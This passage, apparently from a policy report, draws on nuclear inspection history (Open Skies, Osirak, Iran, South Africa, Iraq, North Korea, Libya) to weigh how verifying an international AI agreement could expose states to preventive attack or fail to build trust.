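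Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Daley notes that the method was real but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, and supporters could emphasise how hard the method would be to carry out. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they couldn't agree on inspections.

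An AI agreement would face a harder version of this problem if one secret training run could produce a decisive lead. Inspectors would then need a high chance of catching a single violation, as in the first row of the table. Daley argues that they would also have to catch it before the run ended, since the developer can copy a finished model.

### The Treaty on Open Skies

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each member accepted a quota of unarmed observation flights over its territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

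The rules gave the visitor wide access but limited what it could learn. A member could fly over any part of another's territory at 72 hours' notice, and the host could restrict the route for flight safety but not to hide military secrets. The rules limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The host could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand, send its own observers on the flight, or insist on using its own plane. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which helped countries without spy satellites.

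Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights, so aerial inspection worked in practice. But when the treaty was signed, the Cold War was over, and American and Russian satellites had been photographing both countries' bases for decades. The flights gave either country little new help in planning an attack. The treaty is therefore better evidence that inspection becomes acceptable once it exposes little than that Soviet leaders were wrong to reject it in 1955.

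The old dispute returned when relations worsened. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic Sea, and near the border with Georgia, and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help it target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Khrushchev had made a similar charge against Eisenhower's plan 65 years earlier.

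The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they wouldn't pass their pictures to Washington. It wasn't satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021. The other members kept the treaty in force, but it no longer covered the two countries for which Eisenhower had proposed the idea.

### Where a weaker AI power differs

A state that is behind in AI might share the Soviet complaint about equal access. If the leading state's companies publish research, talk to reporters and describe their data centers to investors, while the lagging state's companies say little, equal inspections will reveal more new information about the lagging state. The complaint depends on how open the two countries are rather than on which is ahead, so a small democracy with a free press would have less reason to make it.

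Hiding targets is harder than it was in 1955. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think outsiders can probably see AI projects fairly well at present, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. They warn that projects may become harder to see as the technology changes. For now, a weaker power may get little protection from refusing to say where its largest data centers are, though details of their power supply and computer security could still be worth hiding.

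Of the Soviet reasons for secrecy, the need to hide weakness applies least to AI programs. Soviet missiles and bombers were what deterred an attack, so revealing how few there were would have lowered the rival's expected cost of attacking. A nuclear-armed state can reveal that its AI program is small and keep the same nuclear deterrent. Suppose its rival starts with q at 0.5, s at 0.6 and L at 100, and expects retaliation to cost 25 (C). The expected benefit of attacking is 30, which exceeds C, so the rival attacks. If disclosure shows that the program is too small to produce a decisive lead soon, and q falls to 0.2, the benefit falls to 12 while C stays at 25. A state that has no nuclear weapons, or that depends on AI for its defence, is closer to the Soviet position.

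Even a nuclear-armed state can't be sure that disclosing that its AI program is weak will reassure a rival. If the rival expects the program to catch up, it may treat the present weakness as a reason to attack soon. But boasting would be worse, since it would make the program seem more dangerous before the state had any new way to deter an attack. It could also lead the rival to speed up its own program, as the United States did with its missiles.

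A weaker AI power could also gain more from mutual openness than the Soviet Union could, since the Soviets already had the map of Hanford. A state that is behind in AI may know where the leader's data centers are, but not what the leader's unreleased models can do or how soon the leader expects a decisive lead. If the weaker state fears that lead, opening its own program to inspection could be worth it to learn how close the leader is.

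## Declared nuclear sites that were attacked anyway

Iraq and Iran let international inspectors into their declared nuclear sites, but foreign aircraft bombed those sites anyway. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. In June 2025 Israel, later joined by the United States, struck Iran's uranium enrichment plants. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid its forces and nobody attacked them.

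The inspectors in both countries worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agrees to declare its nuclear material and accept the agency's safeguards. These are checks, mostly by accounting and inspection, that none of the material has gone into weapons.

### What the inspectors checked at Osirak

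Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1970. Twelve days after the raid, Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, described the safeguards to the UN Security Council (*2288th Meeting*, 1981). In June 1980 France had delivered a first load of fuel containing about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, pure enough for a bomb. Inspectors examined the fuel on arrival and again in January 1981 and found nothing missing.

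Eklund thought Iraq could have cheated in two ways. It could have removed the fuel and extracted the uranium, so inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements to make sure none were dummies. Or it could have surrounded the reactor core with ordinary uranium, some of which would have turned into plutonium. This might have produced 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Eklund said the extra uranium would have been bulky enough for any visiting inspector to see.

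Later evidence supports him on the fuel. The IAEA's *Inspection of Tamuz satisfactory* reports that two inspectors returned in November 1981 and found all 39 French fuel assemblies. Israel had therefore bombed a site where none of the declared fuel was missing.

### Why the findings did not reassure Israel

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, answered Eklund at the same meeting. He drew on a memorandum by three French scientists who thought a determined government could get around the safeguards. Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and Blum said that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited since 1976. They came three or four times a year, gave notice, and could inspect only what Iraq had declared, so they would not see a plutonium separation plant that Iraq had secretly built elsewhere.

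The timing of the visits was a serious weakness. With three evenly spaced visits a year, a state that removed fuel the day after one visit would have about four months before the next. Inspections that far apart protect a rival only if making a bomb takes longer than four months, or if the rival can act very quickly once it is warned.

Iraq could also stop the visits. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, it told the agency that inspectors could not get to Baghdad for the time being. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, so Iraq could have obeyed the rules until it had what it needed and then sent the inspectors away. Safeguards could show where the fuel was in January, but they couldn't ensure that Saddam Hussein, whose government considered itself at war with Israel, would leave it there.

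Blum also asked what the program was for. Iraq had plenty of oil and no commercial nuclear power program, yet it was stockpiling uranium and buying equipment suited to separating plutonium. It had also turned down a French fuel that was not enriched enough for a bomb. Accepting that fuel would probably have reassured Israel more than an extra inspection, because Iraq could not have used the fuel itself in a weapon. Iraq could still have tried to make plutonium, which the French scientists thought would work with either fuel.

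The two sides disagreed mainly about what Iraq would later do with Osirak's ability to make plutonium. They disagreed less about the physics than the tone of the debate suggests. A French official who objected to an estimate that the reactor could make 10 kilograms of plutonium a year proposed 5 instead.

There was also confusion about a room under the reactor. Israel said its aircraft had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres down, and later corrected the depth to four metres. Eklund replied that inspectors knew the room well. It housed machinery for the control rods, and its shielding made it useless for producing plutonium. Inspectors keep much of what they see confidential, so a rival may learn their conclusion without seeing the evidence that would settle such a doubt.

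### What the raid did to Iraq's program

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

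This doesn't prove that Iraq would never have built a bomb if Israel hadn't attacked. Blum quoted a report in which an official or diplomat at the IAEA said many people there thought Iraq probably wanted nuclear weapons one day. But Osirak was a poor place to make them, because it wasn't well equipped to produce plutonium and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on leaked documents that describe secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting a weapon.

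The raid led Iraq to replace a nuclear program that inspectors could watch with a secret one. Inspectors uncovered most of it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

### What inspectors had reported about Iran

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel enriched to about 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and the step from there to 90 is short.

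The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, described Iran's uranium enrichment in detail. It listed how many groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were installed and running at each plant, and often which hall they were in. Fordow, a plant under a mountain near Qom, was making more than 34 kilograms a month of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency's board made the report public on 11 June, two days before Israel attacked.

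IAEA inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, two days before the attack began, according to the September edition of the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency estimated that on 13 June, the day the attack began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

IAEA inspectors knew much less about what Iran might have outside its declared sites. Since February 2021 Iran had not let them inspect the places where it made centrifuges, so they no longer knew how many it had. On 9 June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. The IAEA (2025) could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran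 announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that there was no cause for concern as long as the IAEA was monitoring Iran. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, he claimed that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in 32 states, or 72 percent, took place in Iran. But the inspectors were tracking a growing stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. The size of that stock frightened Israel, and more inspections made the reported figure more reliable.

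The inspectors did not report that Iran was building a bomb. Truthout's *IAEA Head* quotes Grossi as saying the agency had no proof "of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". Israel attacked because of what Iran could do soon and what it might be hiding.

Iran is therefore a poor test of full disclosure. It was open about its declared plants, secretive about its centrifuge workshops, and evasive about its past nuclear work. Nobody bombed its plants from 2016 to 2019, when inspectors had much wider access and Iran kept its enrichment under agreed limits, though the limits may have mattered more than the access.

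### What Iran alleged and what is proved

In June 2025, shortly before the attack, Iran announced that its spies had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Iranian sources claimed that these proved "complete coordination" between the IAEA and Israel, and that someone had secretly passed Iran's classified messages to Israel. The commentary site Fair Observer repeats a further allegation that Grossi had supplied the names of Iranian scientists.

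The published documents are weak evidence for this. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) describes alleged records of meetings between Grossi and an Israeli representative, including a request for an urgent meeting in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador to the agency and did not become its head until 2019. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch, but Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and so not a neutral source.

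Grossi called the accusations "lies" in November 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). He said the sites and much of what went on inside them were well known to the public.

The IAEA admitted one lapse. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that after visiting Fordow on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design description to Vienna instead of leaving them on site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. It maintained that they described part of the interior but contained nothing that endangered the plant's security, and that nobody had breached confidentiality. Iran barred both inspectors.

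No public evidence shows that the pages or any other confidential inspection data reached Israel, but theft can't be ruled out. The agency had accused Iran of obtaining its confidential papers, and Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency claimed to have conclusive evidence. If Iran could obtain such papers, another country's intelligence service might have too.

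Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also made an accusation that doesn't depend on any leak. He said Grossi "directly facilitated" both the board's resolution and the bombings, according to Iran International. The agency denied that its report supported the strike. The report and the resolution gave Israel something to cite, but they probably didn't cause the attack, because Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

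### Inspections after the strikes

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September they agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation. Iran then opened almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran to inspectors, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, but none of the bombed enrichment plants. Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a new resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports.

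The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran was discussing its nuclear program with the United States at the time, as it had been before the 2025 strikes (Dawn, *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog*, 2026). The new war damaged more nuclear facilities. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

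By November 2026, inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only visits in the previous quarter had been to the undamaged Bushehr power station. Nobody outside Iran could confirm what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran had announced the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never entered the plant, and *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that even its location remains unconfirmed.

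The Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. In Citizen Digital's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, Gharibabadi replies that a country cannot bomb inspected sites and then complain that it has lost access to them. Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it has now been attacked twice and has good reason to think that showing where the uranium is would invite a third attack.

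The strikes set back the program by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also left the attackers less able to judge what remained. Before the attack, the agency could estimate the most dangerous part of the stock to a fraction of a kilogram, but seventeen months later it could not say where any of it was.

### Four ways disclosure can expose a state

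A disclosure can show an attacker where or when to strike, confirm a capability the attacker fears, or identify key people. Israel seems to have needed little help from inspectors to learn most of this.

**Location.** Osirak was a large construction project with many French and Italian engineers, and Iranian aircraft had already attacked the same research center in September 1980. In Iran, an opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed Fordow in 2009. Israeli agents also stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), Fordow began as part of Iran's earlier weapons program, and its code name appears in the archive. So some of the information went from Israeli intelligence to the inspectors. An underground plant's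 layout is more useful to an attacker than its address, and the public record doesn't settle whether inspection data helped attackers learn the layout.

Israel wanted to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The deadline for the attack therefore depended on the construction schedule. Israel's 2025 attack on Iran came a day after the IAEA board's resolution, but also a day after President Trump's sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal ran out.

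Disclosure probably mattered most as evidence of Iran's capability. Israel and the United States had their own estimates of Iran's uranium, but they couldn't publish them without endangering their sources. The agency's figures were public and came from people who had measured the material. They raised q, the belief that the program was dangerous, among governments that might have dismissed an Israeli claim. They may also have lowered C, the cost of attacking, by making the attack easier to justify abroad.

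Israel said that it killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. No public evidence shows that Israel got their names from inspectors, and other sources existed. The Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's earlier weapons work, on a public sanctions list in 2007, before his assassination in 2020. Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist in Iraq's nuclear program, was killed in Paris in 1980 while on business connected with the program's reactor, and many people suspect Israel.

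### Attacks on data centers

Data centers have also been attacked. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies and other businesses lost services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

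Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that the Bahrain strike was meant to reveal how far such data centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Although this may be propaganda, it suggests that civilian customers give a data center limited protection when an enemy suspects that the armed forces also use it. The attack shows that a government will hit commercial computing sites without an inspection report to guide it. But it isn't an example of a preventive attack on an AI program, because it was part of a war already under way and was not aimed at a training run.

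A data center's address is therefore hardly worth hiding, but other details are harder for an attacker to find.

| Kind of exposure | What a rival can often learn unaided | What a disclosure might add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the largest data centers are | Which of them does the most important work |
| Timing | When a building is finished or a model goes on sale | When a training run starts and ends |
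| Capability | How released models perform | How unreleased models perform |
| People | Who publishes research or leads a company | Who controls access to the model weights |

Timing may matter even more than it did at Osirak, because a developer can copy a finished model to other sites. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and an attack during the run has an 80 percent chance of stopping the program but achieves nothing at any other time. A rival that picks a day of the year at random has about a 20 percent chance of success. With q at 0.4, L at 100 and C at 15, it expects to gain about 8, which is less than C, so it holds back. If it knows the dates of the run, it expects to gain 32, which is more than C, so it attacks.

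A rival with good spies may already know the dates, but the government can rarely be sure of that. What Israel knew about Iran became clear only after the attack began.

An attacker would also have to consider that it could lose sight of the program after a strike. Iran had to move or bury heavy containers to hide its uranium, and satellites could photograph vehicles near the tunnels. Model weights are easier to hide because they fit on a few storage devices. If a government expelled inspectors after a strike on a data center, the attacker might never find out whether the model had survived.

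## Proving that a secret weapons program has ended

Before the 2025 attacks, inspectors could measure the uranium that Iran had declared, but they couldn't tell whether Iran had more elsewhere. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places and measuring what is there. They can check completeness only by searching everywhere else or working out how much uranium there should be.

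An inspection that finds nothing reassures a rival more if it was likely to find a hidden weapon. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is hiding a weapon. If inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding any such weapon and found nothing, the rival's estimate falls to about 5 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the inspectors would need at least a 96 percent chance of finding a weapon if there was one.

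The IAEA's original safeguards focused on declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that these safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, as in Iraq. The agency later gained wider powers to investigate tips about suspicious sites, and Baker knows of no major failure since then in countries that accepted those powers. But few of those countries are known to have tried to cheat, and successful cheating would not appear in the record.

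### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. Its white minority government decided to build them in 1974, when it was fighting a war on its northern border. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who investigated the program for the IAEA, counts six completed devices and an unfinished seventh. All were of the simplest type, in which a gun fires one piece of enriched uranium into another.

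By 1989 the war was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. South Africa stopped producing nuclear weapons that November, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them. They melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the last of the uranium went back on 6 September, ten days before its safeguards agreement came into force.

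The agreement required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, but not what it had done with it. The inventory it submitted in October didn't mention the weapons, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out. Foreign observers guessed that such a large stock of highly enriched uranium had come from a bomb program. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government feared an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. He also thought South Africa's political conflict made it hard to admit the truth.

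The IAEA sent a team to check whether the declaration was complete. In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the IAEA said that the team had found "no evidence" of missing sites or material. Yet the inspectors had already visited two places that had belonged to the weapons program. At Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, they saw a metal building and heard that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop, but nobody told them that the range also had two shafts for underground nuclear tests. At the Pelindaba research center near Pretoria, officials said, correctly, that the abandoned Building 5000 had held general-purpose equipment for studying chain reactions, but the bomb program had used that equipment.

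The team was right that the uranium was all accounted for, because the material from the bombs was back in the declared stock, and it was right that nobody had tested a bomb at Vastrap. But the list of nuclear material, though correct and complete, did not reveal that there had been a weapons program.

President de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the country's nuclear bombs on 24 March 1993. Kelley writes that the government expected elections and the end of apartheid, and wanted to leave a clear record. The government invited the IAEA to visit any site connected with the program, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require this.

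### How inspectors tested the account

The inspectors had no bombs to examine, so they checked whether South Africa's story was consistent with what the program had left behind. The best evidence was the uranium. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and divides it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste. It can't create or destroy uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, so

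uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 0.711 percent, or 1,422 kilograms, is uranium-235. It produces 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 360 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 1,062 kilograms should be in the waste, at a concentration of about 0.53 percent. If the operators' measurement of that concentration is too low by 0.02 percentage points, 40 kilograms will seem to be missing, which is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

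South Africa's uranium accounts for the pilot plant that had made its bomb material didn't balance at first. The plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they thought the depleted uranium was worth little and had no formal program for checking how accurately they measured it.

The inspectors went through thousands of operating records, some from the mid-1970s, that showed what entered and left the plant and when it had shut down. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, so the inspectors were lucky that South Africa still had the older ones. Engineers also documented chemical losses specific to the plant. In its next report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA said the discrepancy had shrunk enough that it was reasonable to consider the figures consistent.

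A balance can still look right if a state leaves out both some of the feed and the product made from it. So the inspectors also used the plant's operating records and technical data to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. Records of electricity use, available from 1980, helped show whether the plant had run as declared. The estimate was consistent with the declared amount.

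Next they traced the uranium to Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and back. Their audit showed that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium it had received. They also compared logbooks describing how each device was built with engineers' handwritten lists of the parts they had removed. The identification numbers on the surviving parts matched the records.

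The inspectors interviewed the program's leading staff and asked to visit places that South Africa had not listed. The government granted every request. The inspectors saw a vault for nuclear weapons in an ammunition depot and a disused coal mine where the first device had been stored for a time. They also visited a firing range where armour-piercing weapons had been tested, but found no apparent link to the bomb program.

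In July 1993, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency watched workers fill South Africa's nuclear test shafts at Vastrap with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. The agency and South Africa had agreed to count the shafts as useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than building new ones.

Cooperation made the work much easier. The inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. Kelley (2023) estimates in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, and checking the uranium took hundreds more. Inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 1995 took about 3,000 person-days, not counting a large support staff.

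### What the delay cost

South Africa waited 17 months after its first declaration to admit that it had built bombs, and by then it had destroyed much of the evidence. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the program's documents on 17 March 1993, and officials finished the day before the speech in which he made the admission. The engineers had kept no records of how they took apart the first device or the experimental models. No one had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the program used, because staff regarded both as ordinary metal.

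South Africa's government had a good reason to destroy its bomb designs, because they could have helped another country build weapons. The IAEA's inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and keeping the archive for only three more months in case they had further questions. Kelley still concludes that a state shouldn't destroy evidence until inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. It could instead seal the designs and let a few people with the right clearance study them first. In South Africa's case, Kelley was the only IAEA employee with that clearance.

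The announcement didn't satisfy the African National Congress, which was about to win power and demanded the official report on the dismantling. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* also quotes an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American nuclear weapons expert, that 250 kilograms of enriched uranium were unaccounted for. He assumed that six bombs would have used 25 kilograms each, or 150 out of a stock of 400. According to later accounts, each device contained about 55 kilograms. Seven cores of that size would contain 385 kilograms, nearly the whole stock. Outsiders who didn't know the design could easily think that most of the uranium was missing.

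Some questions remained open. South Africa had agreed to the visits on condition that inspectors didn't investigate its foreign suppliers or its military delivery systems. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and didn't prevent the IAEA from reaching a conclusion. But he found that a former bomb factory was making magnets suitable for enrichment centrifuges in 1993, and suspects that this work may have helped a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The cause of a flash that an American satellite detected near the South Atlantic in September 1979 is also still disputed. South Africa says it didn't finish its first device until two months after the flash.

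The IAEA finished checking South Africa's original inventory in 1995, but it didn't formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. By then the agency had lost most of its records of the 1993 visits. A clerk destroyed some that had turned up in 2008. South Africa still kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection. Other governments trusted the country, and the delay never put it at serious risk of attack.

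### Why Iraq could not convince its enemies

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, see any document and question anyone. Iraq had to declare its nuclear activities and its chemical, biological and missile programs. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks inspectors found undeclared plants and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material, so they had good reason to distrust Iraq's later declarations.

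Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it couldn't later prove how many it had destroyed. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over many documents it had been hiding, which made its past concealment even clearer.

Someone could always suspect another place, and the inspectors investigated many rumours that turned out to be false. Kelley describes French military divers searching the Tigris for pipes that might have cooled a reactor hidden under a housing complex. An American dam engineer visited a huge dam near Mosul, in case its construction was a cover for nuclear work. Some of the agency's samples contained traces of nuclear material from its own laboratories, which led inspectors to accuse Iraq of work it had not done.

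After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned former officials. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its findings, Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once the UN lifted sanctions. So Iraq was telling the truth when it said it had no such weapons, but its rivals had reason to doubt its intentions.

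Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq continued to obstruct inspections because the inspections could help the United States overthrow Saddam. They draw on evidence that the political scientist Gregory Koblentz collected. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons programs, also protected Saddam himself. Inspectors had to investigate the office and Saddam's palaces to be sure that the programs had ended, but doing so would also have taught them how to get past his guards. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such places. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

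Kelley's account supports the view that the inspectors were close to American intelligence. Nearly all the Americans on the early nuclear teams belonged to the intelligence branch of the Department of Energy. Western intelligence officers in Bahrain briefed inspectors before they entered Iraq and debriefed them when they came out. In September 1991 a team that was about 90 percent American raided two office buildings for documents. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. The raids revealed important facts about the bomb program that were useful for verification as well as espionage.

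The Iraq Survey Group put more weight on Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical or biological weapons. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had been more worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman think the investigators misread his motives. The obstruction at palaces and security offices fits their explanation better, since Saddam could have kept Iran guessing by blocking visits almost anywhere. But fear of Iran may help explain why he didn't try harder to prove that the weapons were gone. Before 1995, Iraq was also hiding parts of its old programs.

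American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose they began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq had such weapons, and expected it to obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time if it did and 10 percent of the time if it did not. An obstructed visit would then raise their estimate to 90 percent. If they had realised that Saddam's fear of a coup would lead Iraq to obstruct 80 percent of the time even without such weapons, the same visit would have raised their estimate only to 53 percent.

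Debs and Monteiro argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no weapons program. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections, and the war would have been avoided, if the inspections had not endangered Saddam. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost, even during an insurgency. But it did so after the old government had fallen and couldn't obstruct the search.

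Events just before the war also count against Coe and Vaynman's conclusion. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and Iraq let them into the palaces. Kelley says that Iraq cooperated extensively with the IAEA in 2003 and that the agency thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. They still suspected Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, and many American officials wanted to remove Saddam whether he had them or not. By 2003 it may have been too late for inspections to prevent a war, though they could have done so in 1998.

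### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't accept full inspections until 1992. That May it declared its nuclear sites and about 90 grams of plutonium, much less than a bomb needs. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon.

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from equipment at the plant. One form of plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. About 5 percent of this form of plutonium changes in one year, and about 14 percent in three years. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just once. The composition of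 the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

The samples proved that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. It could have been a few grams or several kilograms, and American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors hoped to find out at two places where satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. Kelley notes that it had almost never used its right to do this, because such a demand could cause a crisis. North Korea said the places were military sites and refused.

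On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. South Africa admitted its own program 12 days later, and *US, IAEA flayed for double standards* (1993), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reported that the admission strengthened complaints of unequal treatment. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in 1994 it removed the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The American government considered bombing Yongbyon. A deal that October froze the program before resolving what had happened to the missing plutonium.

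North Korea probably expected the inspectors to have less precise methods. By giving a figure for its plutonium, it let them compare its account with physical evidence, and the mismatch made the rest of the declaration suspect. An honest declaration might also have caused alarm, since North Korea would have had to admit making more plutonium, but it could have handed the material over and asked for something in return. A state that reveals only part of a program needs to say what it is leaving out, as South Africa did when it told inspectors in advance that they couldn't investigate its foreign suppliers.

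### Libya and the limits of belief

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Kelley thinks Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, acted because he had seen the invasion of Iraq. Libya also wanted to end its isolation and American sanctions, and had been looking for a deal before the war. Its nuclear program was failing anyway. Libya had bought centrifuges from Khan's network but was far from being able to make a bomb.

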